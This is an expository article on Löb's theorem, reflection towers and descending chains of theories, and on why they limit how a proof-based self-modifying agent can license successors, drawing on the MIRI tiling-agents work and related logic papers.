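# Endless Chains of Theories in Which Each Vouches for the Next: Construction, Unsoundness and Use in Self-Modifying Agents

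## What a parent must prove before it builds a successor

In mathematical logic, a theory is a set of axioms that a computer could list, together with everything provable from them. The theories discussed here all contain basic arithmetic, and the usual example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers. Roughly speaking, one theory vouches for another when it proves that whatever the other proves is true. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that no consistent theory can vouch for itself. It does not rule out an infinite sequence of different theories T_0, T_1, T_2, ... in which each one vouches for the next. Logicians and AI researchers have built several such chains, but in every one so far, the theories either prove false statements or vouch for each other only in a weaker sense.

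AI researchers came to the subject through a question about machines that improve themselves. If a machine acts only when it has a proof that the action is good, what must it prove before it builds another machine or rewrites itself? Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff took up this question in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

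### Two registers and a rule of action

In a toy case, a machine has two registers that start at 0, and its goal is to leave in them two numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12, namely 6 and 2. Success earns $20, leaving the registers alone earns nothing, and any other result costs $1,000. If the machine writes a pair that is right with probability p, it gains on average 20p − 1,000(1 − p) dollars, which is positive only if p is above about 98 percent. So the machine writes a pair only if it has found a proof, in some fixed theory T, that writing this pair leads to the goal. For 6 and 2 the proof is two lines of arithmetic. If the machine finds no proof, it leaves the registers at 0 and loses nothing.

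Now let this machine, the parent, have the option of building a second one, the child, which follows the same rule with a theory S in place of T. The child may be faster or have a better way of searching for proofs. (For a puzzle this easy nobody would bother, but the puzzle stands in for tasks where the search is long.) Building the child is itself an action, so the parent needs a proof in T that it ends well. The rule has to relax a little at this point, since a child that finds no proof will do nothing. What the parent must prove is that the registers end up either untouched or holding a right pair. Write φ(x, y) for "x + y = 8 and x · y = 12". The argument then runs as follows, for all numbers x and y:

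1. If the child writes x and y, then S proves φ(x, y).
2. If S proves φ(x, y), then φ(x, y).
3. So if the child writes x and y, then φ(x, y).

The opening line is ordinary program verification: the parent inspects the child's source code and finds that the write command runs only after a proof checker has accepted a proof. The conclusion is what the parent must prove. The argument depends on the trust step between them, which infers that a statement is true because it has a proof in S. A human engineer reading the child's code would take this step without noticing, because she believes the axioms of S. The parent's rule requires it to prove the step in T.

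Less artificial examples need the trust step too. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies an agent with a default action, the fallback, and a clever but not fully trusted component, the suggester, which proposes other actions. The agent takes a proposed action only if a verifier accepts a proof that its expected utility is at least that of the fallback. Only this inequality needs a proof. The agent can be uncertain about the world, because expected utility already averages over what might happen. Suppose the agent considers turning into a successor of the same design, whose proofs are in S. T proves from the successor's code that, for every observation, the successor either takes its own fallback or takes an action for which S proves the inequality. If it takes the fallback, the inequality holds because the two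 sides are equal. If it takes a suggested action, T has shown only that S proves the inequality, and the agent needs the trust step to conclude the inequality itself. The paper also makes two assumptions about the environment, that the action really installs the successor and that the successor's fallback would do at least as well as the present one. With these assumptions and the trust step, the agent can approve the successor.

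The design closely resembles the Gödel machine of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement.

### Proofs that do not exist yet

The parent can do without the trust step when it is given the child's proof and its own theory is at least as strong as the child's. Suppose that T contains all the axioms of S and that the parent has a proof in S of φ(6, 2). The parent can check the proof line by line, and the same text is also a proof in T, so the parent needs no opinion about S in general. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes present-day systems in which a small trusted checker accepts a change to the running program only when a machine-checked proof comes with it.

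The parent has to decide whether to build the child before the child has found any proofs. To see those proofs beforehand, it would have to complete the child's search itself for every situation the child might meet, and then it would have no use for the child. An agent that could predict in detail what its successors will do would already be as smart as they are, according to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a further paper by Fallenstein and Soares. They call this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *Vingean reflection*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the example of a chess program that can model itself. The program would not spend another minute on a move if it expected its further thoughts to aim at losing, but it cannot know those thoughts in advance, so it has to judge them by their general character.

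The parent still needs the trust step even if it stays on and checks each of the child's proofs before the child acts, using a proof checker that never changes. This arrangement is sensible, because checking a proof takes far less computation than finding one. But when the parent approves a proof tomorrow, it will learn only that a certain proof checker accepted a certain proof. To justify today's action by what will follow from it, the parent must already be able to infer from such acceptance that the goal will be achieved, for proofs that nobody has written yet.

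### The soundness schema

Stating the trust step inside T requires a sentence of arithmetic that expresses "S proves φ". Kurt Gödel coded formulas and proofs as numbers. A computer can decide, line by line, whether a given number codes a proof of φ from the axioms of S, and arithmetic can express any property that a computer can decide. So "S proves φ" becomes "some number codes a proof of φ from the axioms of S", which logicians write as □φ when it is clear which theory they mean.

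The soundness schema of S consists of the following axiom for every formula φ(x):

> For all x: if S proves φ(x), then φ(x).

The uniform reflection schema for a theory S has one axiom for each formula φ(n), which says that for every number n, if S proves φ(n), then φ(n) holds. T vouches for S when T proves all of these axioms. The parent in the register example needs only the axiom for its particular φ, since a single number can code the pair x and y.

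The schema is an infinite list because, as Alfred Tarski proved, no formula of arithmetic picks out all the true sentences of arithmetic. Without an extra truth predicate, nobody can write down the single claim "every theorem of S is true", so Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies*, treat the schema as an approximation to that claim. The words "for all x" inside each axiom also matter. If a parent instead had a separate axiom for each pair of numbers, such as one for 6 and 2 and another for 5 and 9, it could deal with any given pair. But a proof uses only finitely many axioms, so this parent might be unable to reach a conclusion about whichever pair the child will choose.

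### Löb's theorem

The required proof fails when the successor keeps the parent's own theory, S = T. This is the obvious choice, since most sensible rewrites would leave the proof checker unchanged.

When φ is "0 = 1", the soundness schema gives the axiom "if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 is not 1, this amounts to "S does not prove 0 = 1", which means that S is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of the kind considered here proves its own consistency, so a theory that proves its own soundness schema is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a parent that used one could find a proof in favour of any pair, and its rule of action would be worthless.

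Löb's theorem is sharper because it applies to each formula separately. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T already proves φ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, PA can prove that a sentence's provability implies its truth only in the trivial case where it already proves the sentence. The theorem answered the logician Leon Henkin's question of whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. It is, since such a sentence is constructed so that its provability implies its truth.

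The proof is short. It uses three facts about provability in T, for any sentences A and B:

- (a) If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- (b) T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- (c) T proves □A → □□A.

Fact (a) holds because T can verify a given proof by plain computation, and (b) because two proofs joined together make a third. Fact (c) is (a) again, carried out inside T. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. By Gödel's method of self-reference there is a sentence L for which T proves that L is equivalent to □L → φ. Then T proves each of these lines:

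1. L → (□L → φ), which is half of the equivalence.
2. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 1 by (a) and (b).
3. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 2 by (b).
4. □L → □φ, from line 3, because (c) turns □L into □□L.
5. □L → φ, from line 4 and the supposition.
6. L, because line 5 is the other side of the equivalence.
7. □L, from line 6 by (a).
8. φ, from lines 5 and 7.

The proof uses the supposition only once, at line 5. Taking φ to be "0 = 1" gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Löb also showed that PA proves a formalized version of his theorem, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. This version matters once theories prove things about one another's proofs.

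The same result holds for a formula with a variable. Suppose that T proves its own soundness axiom for φ(x). If "for all x, φ(x)" is provable in T, then so is each instance, and by the axiom each instance is true. T can carry out this argument itself, so it proves that if "for all x, φ(x)" is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, T then proves "for all x, φ(x)". In the register example, T would prove that all numbers x and y have sum 8 and product 12, and so that 5 + 9 = 8. In the agent of Fallenstein and Soares, T would prove that every action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, which would make the fallback the worst possible policy.

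If the agent instead reasons in a theory that is presumably consistent, such as ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory), the trust step is missing. The agent then cannot justify even a rewrite that changes nothing important. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle.

Löb's theorem does not seem to obstruct agents that reason probabilistically, but self-trust may still be unsafe for them. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) places the obstacle with logical agents that must prove that their actions meet some criterion, and credits Stuart Armstrong with the remark that it does not apply to probabilistic reasoners. However, Fallenstein and Soares point to a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that used probabilities to get round the obstacle, and that turned out to let an agent put off a task forever, in almost the same way as proof-based systems with too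 much trust in themselves. In the 2015 abstract, MIRI conceded that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defended proof as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

### Consistent theories that are false

A theory is consistent when it proves no contradiction, and sound when all its theorems are true of the ordinary natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory need not be sound. By Gödel's second theorem, PA does not prove its own consistency, so adding the opposite claim, "some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA", gives a consistent theory, PA + "PA is inconsistent". This theory is unsound because PA is consistent and no such number exists.

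Models help explain how a false theory can be consistent. A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms hold. The ordinary natural numbers are the standard model of PA. Gödel's completeness theorem says that every consistent theory has a model, so PA + "PA is inconsistent" has one too. That model contains an element c that satisfies the formula "c codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". For each ordinary number, PA proves by direct checking that the number does not code such a proof, so c must be larger than all of them. Models that contain extra "numbers" like c, larger than every ordinary number, are called nonstandard. The "proof" that c codes has more than any ordinary number of symbols, so nobody could write it down.

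A theory is consistent if it has a model, and sound if the standard model is one of its models. All the models of PA + "PA is inconsistent" are nonstandard.

The example also depends on a gap that will be important for endless chains. For each number n, PA proves that n does not code a contradiction in PA, but it does not prove the single statement that no number codes one.

A machine that used such a theory would do sums correctly, because the theory contains PA and does not contradict it. But the machine could also prove that a program halts when the program actually runs forever. One such program searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA and halts only if it finds one.

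### Degrees of soundness

The machine's sums are right but its claim about halting is wrong because the two kinds of claim differ in logical form. Logicians sort statements by their quantifiers, the phrases "for all" and "there is". In the table below, a checkable fact is one a computer can settle by a finite calculation.

| Form | Shape | Example in arithmetic | Example as a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
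| Π1 | for all x, a checkable fact | Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. | At no time does the machine destroy the world. |
| Σ1 | there is an x with a checkable fact | Some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. | At some time the button gets pressed. |
| Σ2 | there is an x such that for all y, a checkable fact | There is a number above which no two primes differ by 2. | From some time on, the machine makes no more errors. |

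The pattern continues: a Π2 statement has the shape "for all x there is a y", and each further level adds one more alternation.

If a parent's goal is a Π1 statement, the parent needs to know only that the child's theory is consistent. Suppose that a consistent theory S proved that every x passes some test, but a certain number n fails it. A finite calculation shows that n fails, and S contains enough arithmetic to prove the outcome of any finite calculation. S would then prove both that n passes and that n fails, which a consistent theory cannot do. Fallenstein and Soares consider a goal of this kind, that "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world" holds for all times ℓ. Consistency is also enough for the registers, where φ(x, y) is simply a checkable fact.

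Consistency does not guarantee that a theory's Σ1 theorems are true, as PA + "PA is inconsistent" shows. The theory must be 1-consistent. A theory is n-consistent when it is consistent with every true Π_n statement. Łełyk and Walsh record that this is equivalent to proving no false Σ_n statement, and also to proving no false Π_(n+1) statement. When n = 1, a theory S that proves a false Σ1 statement contradicts that statement's negation, which is a true Π1 statement. Conversely, if S contradicts a true Π1 statement, it proves the negation, which is a false Σ1 statement. And if S proves a false Π2 statement, "for all x there is a y such that ...", then the statement fails for some number in place of x, and S proves the false Σ1 statement about that number. The equivalence is provable in a weak fragment of arithmetic, so a parent can use whichever version is convenient.

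Each degree is strictly stronger than the one below it. PA + "PA is inconsistent" is consistent but not 1-consistent. PA + "PA is not 1-consistent" is 1-consistent but not 2-consistent, because the added sentence is a false Σ2 statement. A sound theory is n-consistent for every n.

The register parent has the least to prove on this scale, only that S is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, it cannot prove even this when S is its own theory. It can prove it if T is PA plus the soundness schema for PA and S is PA alone, but then the child's theory is weaker than its parent's.

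## Why ascending towers allow only finitely many successors

A parent that reasons in PA plus the soundness schema for PA can approve a child that reasons in PA, but that child can approve no child of its own. The obvious repair is to give the parent a stronger theory. If T+1 is T plus the soundness schema for T, and T+2 is T+1 plus the soundness schema for T+1, then an agent that reasons in T+2 can build one that reasons in T+1, which can build one that reasons in T. Logicians studied such towers long before anyone thought of using them for machines. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who in 1939 repeatedly extended a theory by a weaker schema with one axiom for each sentence. In 1962 Solomon Feferman replaced Turing's schema with the full soundness schema.

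### Building the tower

The tower does not have to stop at the finite stages. Ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity: after 0, 1, 2, ... comes ω, then ω+1, ω+2 and so on, after all of these ω·2, and much later ω² and ω^ω. Some ordinals, such as 3 or ω+1, come directly after another one. Others, such as ω, have infinitely many ordinals below them and no last one among these, and logicians call them limits. The definition of the tower has a clause for each case:

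- T+0 is T.
- T+(α+1) is T+α together with the soundness schema of T+α.
- If λ is a limit, T+λ is the union of all T+α with α below λ.

T+ω contains the soundness schema of T and of every finite stage T+n. Since a proof uses only finitely many axioms, every theorem of T+ω is already a theorem of some T+n. T+ω proves that T+5 is consistent, and likewise for any other particular n. But by Gödel's second theorem it does not prove the single statement that every T+n is consistent, because that statement amounts to the consistency of T+ω. The next stage, T+ω+1, does prove it. By the same theorem, every stage is strictly stronger than those below it, provided that the tower is consistent. The tower is consistent if T is sound, because each step then adds only true axioms.

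The soundness schema of T+ω refers to proofs from the axioms of T+ω, so stating it requires a formula that lists these axioms. Different formulas can list the same axioms without PA being able to prove that they do, so T+ω+1 depends on how one writes the ordinals down. Turing showed that for every true Π1 statement there is some presentation of ω+1 along which the tower over PA proves that statement. Feferman's completeness theorem extends this to every true statement of arithmetic, using the full schema and presentations of larger ordinals.

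Turing himself called his theorem "of no value". Walsh (2021) explains in *On the hierarchy of natural theories* that the proof encodes the truth of the statement in an odd description of PA's axioms, and one must already know that truth to tell which axioms are being described. The theorem therefore gives no way to find out which statements are true. Designers who wanted to place agents on the tower would first have to fix an ordinary notation for ordinals.

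### Which agents can build which

An agent that reasons in T+α can license a child that reasons in T+β if and only if β is below α. If β is below α, then T+α contains everything in T+(β+1), including the soundness schema of T+β. Now suppose that β is at or above α, so that every proof in T+α is also a proof in T+β. If T+α proved the soundness schema of T+β, it would prove that T+β is consistent, and hence that T+α is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. This argument uses only consistency, so it also applies to the register agents, which needed to prove only their children's consistency.

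Each generation therefore has a smaller ordinal than the one before. The ordinals are well-ordered, meaning that every non-empty collection of them has a smallest member. An endless descent α > β > γ > ... would have no smallest member, so no such descent exists, and every line of descendants ends. The table gives the lengths of some possible lines.

| First agent's theory | Its descendants | Generations of descendants |
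|---|---|---|
| T+3 | T+2, T+1, T | 3 |
| T+ω | T+1,000, T+999, ..., T | 1,001 |
| T+ω+1 | T+ω, T+1,000, ..., T | 1,002 |
| T+ω·2 | T+ω+50, ..., T+ω, T+1,000, ..., T | 1,052 |

An agent at T+3 has a fixed maximum number of successors. An agent at T+ω can choose any finite maximum, but it must settle on some n when it builds its child, and the count only goes down from there. It cannot leave the choice of n to its child, because approving that design would require proving that T+n is trustworthy for all n at once, which is the kind of statement that T+ω does not prove. The agent could choose a number with a thousand digits, and whether that many successors would be enough in practice is a separate question.

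Starting at a higher ordinal makes a line of successors more flexible, but no ordinal makes it endless. Pakhomov and colleagues prove that, over PA, stage α contains transfinite induction along every ordinal β below α. This principle rules out any endless descent from β that a formula of arithmetic can describe. So for each child in the tower that an agent at PA+α can license, the agent can prove that the child's line will end.

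### What each step down loses

The descendants also lose theorems down the chain, including some from ordinary mathematics. The best-known example, from a 1944 paper by Reuben Goodstein, concerns a sequence that starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way, so that 4 is 2^2 and 34 is 2^(2^2+1) + 2. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1. The second step writes the result in base 3 in the same way, replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1. Each later step does the same with the base raised by one.

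The sequence starting from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The one starting from 4 goes 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109 and keeps growing for a very long time, but it reaches 0 after a number of steps that has over 121 million digits.

Every such sequence ends, whatever the first number. Rathjen (2014), in *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, sets out the proof, which attaches an ordinal to each term by putting ω in place of the current base. For the sequence from 4 the ordinals are:

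- 4 = 2^2 gives ω^ω.
- 26 = 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 gives ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2.
- 41 = 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 gives ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1.
- 60 = 2·5² + 2·5 gives ω²·2 + ω·2.

Changing the base leaves the ordinal the same, and subtracting 1 lowers it. The ordinals decrease at every step, so the sequence must stop, for the same reason that a line of agents on the tower must.

PA can prove of each single Goodstein sequence that it ends, because the sequence is a finite calculation and PA can verify any finite calculation. *Accessible independence results for Peano arithmetic* (Kirby and Paris, 1982) showed that PA cannot prove that all of them end. Rathjen proves this with older tools. The ordinals attached to Goodstein sequences all lie below ε0, the first ordinal above all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that PA is consistent if no sequence of ordinals below ε0 that a simple kind of program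 can generate goes down forever. Rathjen shows that one can pad out any such endless descent until it falls so slowly that some Goodstein sequence would stay above it and never reach 0. So if PA could prove that all Goodstein sequences end, it could also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

PA+1 can prove it. Let φ(m) be the formula "the Goodstein sequence that starts from m ends". The argument in PA+1 is short:

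1. For every m, PA proves φ(m).
2. For every m, if PA proves φ(m), then φ(m).
3. So for every m, φ(m).

The second line is an axiom of the soundness schema. The first line has to be a theorem of arithmetic. PA can run the calculation, but that isn't enough, because one would have to know beforehand that the calculation stops. However, each sequence stays below some fixed ordinal smaller than ε0, and PA proves induction up to any such ordinal. *A mathematical commitment without computational strength* (Freund, 2020) uses the further fact that PA itself proves that, for every ordinal below ε0, PA proves induction up to that ordinal. The soundness schema then combines these separate inductions into induction along the whole of ε0. Freund credits Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy with the result that adding the full soundness schema to PA is equivalent to adding induction up to ε0.

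Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft gives Goodstein's theorem as an example of what a successor loses, but they mark the claim that PA+1 proves it as unverified. The claim is correct. Cheng (2024), in *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness*, notes that PA proves the theorem equivalent to the 1-consistency of PA, which is a small part of what the soundness schema asserts.

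Suppose an agent at PA+1 has to decide whether to run a program that takes a number m and counts the steps of the Goodstein sequence starting from m. The agent can prove that the program halts on every input. Its child at PA can prove this for any particular input but not in general, so if the child's rule requires the general proof, it cannot run the program.

If T is sound, each theory T+(α+1) proves that some program halts on every input when T+α does not. One such program, D, takes an input x, looks through the first x proofs in T+α, and picks out those which prove that some program halts on every input. It runs each of these programs on x and returns a number larger than all their results. T+(α+1) proves that D always halts, because its soundness schema for T+α implies that the programs D runs all halt. T+α cannot prove this, because then, for large enough x, D would find the proof that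 it halts, run itself on x, and have to return a number larger than the one it returns.

Starting theories much stronger than PA also have mathematical examples of this kind. *Predicatively unprovable termination of the Ackermannian Goodstein process* (2019) describes a variant of Goodstein's sequences that also always ends, though this cannot be proved in predicative mathematics, which does not accept the real line as a completed totality.

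### A line without a bottom

An endless line of successors therefore needs a sequence of theories that is not indexed by descending ordinals. The sequence also cannot repeat a theory. Each T_n vouches for T_{n+1} and so proves that T_{n+1} is consistent, which means a theory that appeared twice would prove its own consistency and, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, be inconsistent. The theories of a consistent chain must keep getting strictly weaker, at least in consistency strength.

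Endless descents of this sort exist among consistent theories, but all the known examples use theories that logicians constructed for the purpose, with self-reference and similar devices. Walsh reports that natural theories, the ones mathematicians use in practice, can be ranked by consistency strength with no infinite descent, from weak fragments of arithmetic up to strong extensions of set theory. This is an observed pattern that nobody has proved, and it is not clear how anyone could, since "natural theory" has no precise definition.

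An ascending tower can also be defined by self-reference. In the version that Pakhomov and colleagues use, a single formula refers to its own code number and lists the axioms of all the stages at once. This construction needs a computable order that PA can prove to be linear. The order need not be a well-order, so one can write the same definition for an order with no bottom, but this does not guarantee that the resulting theories are consistent.

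*A descending hierarchy of reflection principles* (Visser 1988), a case study of one descending chain, discusses the philosophical difference between the two directions. The logician Albert Visser pictures an ascending hierarchy as someone repeatedly reflecting, in idealised time, on what they already accept. A person who trusts PA reflects on it and comes to trust PA+1, then does the same with PA+1 and comes to trust PA+2. Trust in PA+3 goes back to trust in PA in three steps. Descending hierarchies, Visser writes, "rest on presumption". In T_0 one claims to know that T_1 is sound, in T_1 one claims the same of T_2, and no theory further along was ever accepted on its own account. He calls such theories "thoroughly ungrounded".

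## The simplest endless chain and why it is inconsistent

The most direct way to get a line without a bottom is to write down what each theory should do and repeat it for ever. With PA as the base, let every number n have a theory

> T_n = PA + the soundness schema of T_{n+1}.

For each formula φ, T_0 has the axiom "for all x, if T_1 proves φ(x), then φ(x)". T_1 has the same axioms with T_2 in place of T_1, and so on. Every theory in this chain is inconsistent, even though the chain seems to be what the machines need. Every T_n vouches for T_{n+1} by construction, no ordinal runs out, and a child at T_1 has as many possible descendants as its parent at T_0 had.

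### A circular definition that works

We can ask whether these theories exist before asking whether they are consistent. The ascending tower defines T+3 from T+2, T+2 from T+1, and T+1 from T, which is already fixed. The endless chain defines T_0 from T_1, T_1 from T_2, and so on, so the definition never reaches a theory that is already fixed.

Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* calls this system the "naive waterfall" and points out that diagonalization defines all of its theories at once. Diagonalization is Gödel's method of self-reference, which also supplies the sentence L in the proof of Löb's theorem. A program can likewise contain a complete description of its own source code. Let p be a program that takes a number n and prints the axioms of PA and, for each formula φ, the sentence "for all x, if φ(x) follows from the axioms that p prints on input n+1,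 then φ(x)". To print this sentence, p needs only its own source code and the number n+1. It never has to run itself on n+1, so there is no regress. If T_n is the theory whose axioms p prints on input n, the equations hold, and PA can prove this by analysing the code of p.

### Raising every index by one

The theories T_0 and T_1 are defined the same way and differ only in an index, which suggests a quick refutation. Suppose T_0 has a proof of 0 = 1. The proof uses some axioms of PA and some axioms of the form "if T_1 proves φ(x), then φ(x)". If we raise every index in the proof by one, including any inside φ, then T_1 becomes T_2, T_2 becomes T_3, and so on. The axioms of PA are still axioms, the soundness axioms of T_0 become soundness axioms of T_1, and the last line, 0 = 1, stays the same because it contains no index. The result is a proof of 0 = 1 in T_1.

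Since the conversion is mechanical, T_0 should be able to prove that it works, and hence that T_0 is consistent if T_1 is. T_0 also proves that T_1 is consistent, by the soundness axiom for the formula "0 = 1". So T_0 proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.

The conclusion is right, but the renumbering can fail. An index in a formula of arithmetic is a number, and a proof can use facts about that number that are false of the next, such as that 1 is odd. A sentence can also refer to T_n for every n, which leaves no particular index to raise. A proper argument has to show in some other way that T_0 and T_1 prove the same theorems.

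The easy half is to show that every theorem of T_1 is a theorem of T_0. If T_1 proves a sentence φ, then PA can check the proof, so T_0 proves "T_1 proves φ", and the soundness axiom yields φ. Proving the other half requires a substantial theorem.

### The equations have only one solution

Will Sawin, with some contributions from Benja Fallenstein, proved such a theorem at a MIRI workshop in December 2013, and Stiennon wrote it up. It applies to any system of equations of the form

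> T_i = PA + Ax_i(0), Ax_i(1), Ax_i(2), ...

in which the extra axioms of T_i may refer to what any of the theories T_j proves. Since the theories are not yet fixed when one writes the axioms down, Stiennon adds a placeholder P(j, n) to the language of arithmetic, to be read as "n codes a theorem of T_j". A computer must be able to work out the axiom Ax_i(k) from i and k. A solution is then a listable family of theories U_i that satisfies the equations once the formula "n codes a theorem of U_j" replaces P(j, n). It is part of the definition that PA proves this.

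The theorem says that if the families U_i and V_i both solve the equations, then PA proves that U_i and V_i have the same theorems for every i. For an ascending tower one could show this by induction, starting from the bottom theory and working up. A descending chain gives induction nowhere to start, and Löb's theorem takes over its work. Let E be the statement "for every i, U_i and V_i have the same theorems". The following argument takes place inside PA:

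1. Suppose that PA proves E.
2. Then every U_j proves E, because U_j contains the axioms of PA.
3. So for all j and k, U_j proves that Ax_j(k) with U's provability formula in place of P is equivalent to Ax_j(k) with V's provability formula in place of P.
4. U_j proves the version with U's formula, since U solves the equations. So it also proves the version with V's formula.
5. PA and the versions with V's formula together have the same theorems as V_j. So U_j proves every theorem of V_j.
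6. With U and V exchanged, the same reasoning shows that V_j proves every theorem of U_j. This gives E.

So PA proves "if PA proves E, then E", and by Löb's theorem PA proves E.

Stiennon calls the move to line 3 the "shadiest step" of the proof. That step uses a substitution lemma. Suppose a theory proves that ψ1(x, y) and ψ2(x, y) are equivalent for all x and y. Then, for any formula containing P, the theory also proves that replacing P with ψ1 gives a result equivalent to replacing P with ψ2. The lemma follows from logic alone, by induction on the structure of the formula.

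The lemma applies only if the theory in which the substitution takes place proves that ψ1 and ψ2 are equivalent. It isn't enough for the equivalence to be true. As the ascending towers showed, two formulas can describe the same list of axioms without PA being able to prove it. If E were merely true, U_j might be unable to exchange one provability formula for the other. The argument therefore starts by supposing that PA proves E, which makes E provable in every U_j at line 2. The argument also applies the lemma inside PA to all the theories U_j and all their axioms together, so PA must prove the lemma as a general statement about theories and formulas, which it does.

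The simplest endless chain has an easily guessed solution, in which every U_n is PA with the false axiom 0 = 1 added. Since PA refutes 0 = 1, U_n is inconsistent and proves everything. PA proves that U_{n+1} proves 0 = 1, since this is one of its axioms. The soundness schema of U_{n+1} contains "if U_{n+1} proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". So PA plus this schema proves 0 = 1, and therefore everything, just as U_n does, and the equations hold. By the uniqueness theorem, every other solution has the same theorems, so the theories that the program p lists are also inconsistent, although they look quite different from U_n.

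The theorem also repairs the renumbering argument. Let V_n be T_{n+1}. Then V_n is PA plus the soundness schema of T_{n+2}, which is V_{n+1}, so the shifted sequence solves the same equations as the original. By uniqueness, PA proves that T_0 and T_1 have the same theorems. Since T_0 proves the consistency of T_1, it also proves its own consistency. Stiennon gets the same result from a single self-referential theory U, defined as PA plus the soundness schema of U. The constant sequence U, U, U, ... solves the equations, so by uniqueness every T_n has the same theorems as U.

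In fact one can recover Löb's theorem from the uniqueness theorem. Suppose that a theory U proves "if U proves φ, then φ". Then U solves the equation

> T = PA + the axioms of U + "if T proves φ, then φ".

The theory U + φ also solves it, because PA proves that U + φ proves φ, so the last axiom amounts to φ. By uniqueness, U and U + φ have the same theorems, so U proves φ. Stiennon therefore suggests that one might view the uniqueness theorem as another formulation of Löb's theorem.

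Weakening the axioms to T_n = PA + "T_{n+1} is consistent" does not help by itself, although a register parent needs only the consistency of its child's theory. If every theory in the sequence is inconsistent, PA proves that T_{n+1} is inconsistent. This contradicts the added axiom, so T_n is inconsistent, as assumed. The all-inconsistent sequence therefore satisfies these equations too, and so no other sequence does.

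### No listable chain with a provable descent

A designer could still hope to escape by using theories that do not come from one equation, with different axioms at every step and perhaps much stronger ones near the start. The logician Haim Gaifman asked whether any computable sequence of consistent theories could be such that each proves the consistency of the next. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay answered him independently, as Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, record. Such sequences exist, but only under a restriction, which Łełyk and Walsh state for extensions of PA. Let D be the sentence

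> For every x, T_x proves that T_{x+1} is consistent.

No listable sequence of consistent theories extending PA is such that PA proves D.

The proof is another use of Löb's theorem. Suppose that PA does prove D, and let χ be the sentence "for every x, T_x is inconsistent". (PA must also be able to prove that every T_x contains the axioms of PA, which is immediate if the program that lists the theories prints those axioms first.) One then argues inside PA:

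1. Suppose that PA proves χ.
2. Take any x. Since T_x contains PA, T_x proves χ, and in particular that T_{x+1} is inconsistent.
3. By D, T_x proves that T_{x+1} is consistent.
4. So T_x is inconsistent. Since x was arbitrary, χ follows.

PA thus proves "if PA proves χ, then χ", so by Löb's theorem it proves χ. Since T_0 contains PA, T_0 proves that T_1 is inconsistent. But T_0 also proves that T_1 is consistent, so T_0 is inconsistent. The same holds for every other T_x.

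Every step here is explicit, so one could write out the contradiction in full, and a machine using the first theory of the simplest endless chain might find it in its search.

The argument is an instance of what Pakhomov and Walsh call reflexive induction, a technique due to the logician Ulf Schmerl. In ordinary induction along an order, one proves that a property holds at a point if it holds at every point below. In reflexive induction, one only has to show that the property holds at a point if the theory *proves* that it holds at every point below. By Schmerl's theorem, the property then holds everywhere, provided that the theory itself proves this step. The theorem's proof takes a few lines, uses Löb's theorem, and does not require the order to have a bottom. The theorem therefore suits a descending chain, where the points below T_x are T_{x+1}, T_{x+2} and so on, and the property is inconsistency.

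Pakhomov and Walsh also give a proof that uses Gödel's second theorem. They work over elementary arithmetic (EA), a theory much weaker than PA, and require EA to prove D. Let DS be the sentence "some program lists a sequence of theories such that T_0 is consistent, each theory proves the consistency of the next, and EA proves that each does". Dropping the first member of such a sequence leaves T_1, T_2, T_3, ..., which is a sequence of the same kind. T_0 proves that it is, including that T_1, the new first member, is consistent. So T_0 proves DS, and since T_0 is consistent and contains EA, EA + DS is consistent. One can carry out this reasoning in EA + DS, which therefore proves its own consistency and must be inconsistent. Hence EA refutes DS, and no such sequence exists. This proof also shifts the chain by one place, but it does so by renumbering the theories, without changing the text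 of their proofs.

### What the base theory must leave open

The restriction rules out the most obvious designs. Someone who wants an endless chain will probably write one program that lists the axioms of T_n when given n, make sure that each list contains an axiom about the next theory, and check the design by reading the code. If elementary reasoning about the program is enough to establish D, PA can prove D too, and the theories are inconsistent, even if nobody has written the proof down.

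PA can still prove each instance of D. If T_5 proves the consistency of T_6, a computer can check that proof, so PA proves that T_5 proves the consistency of T_6. The same holds for every other number. So in any consistent listable chain over PA, PA proves every instance of D but not D itself. Similarly, PA proves of each particular number that it does not encode a PA proof of a contradiction, but it does not prove the general statement that no number does, which expresses PA's consistency.

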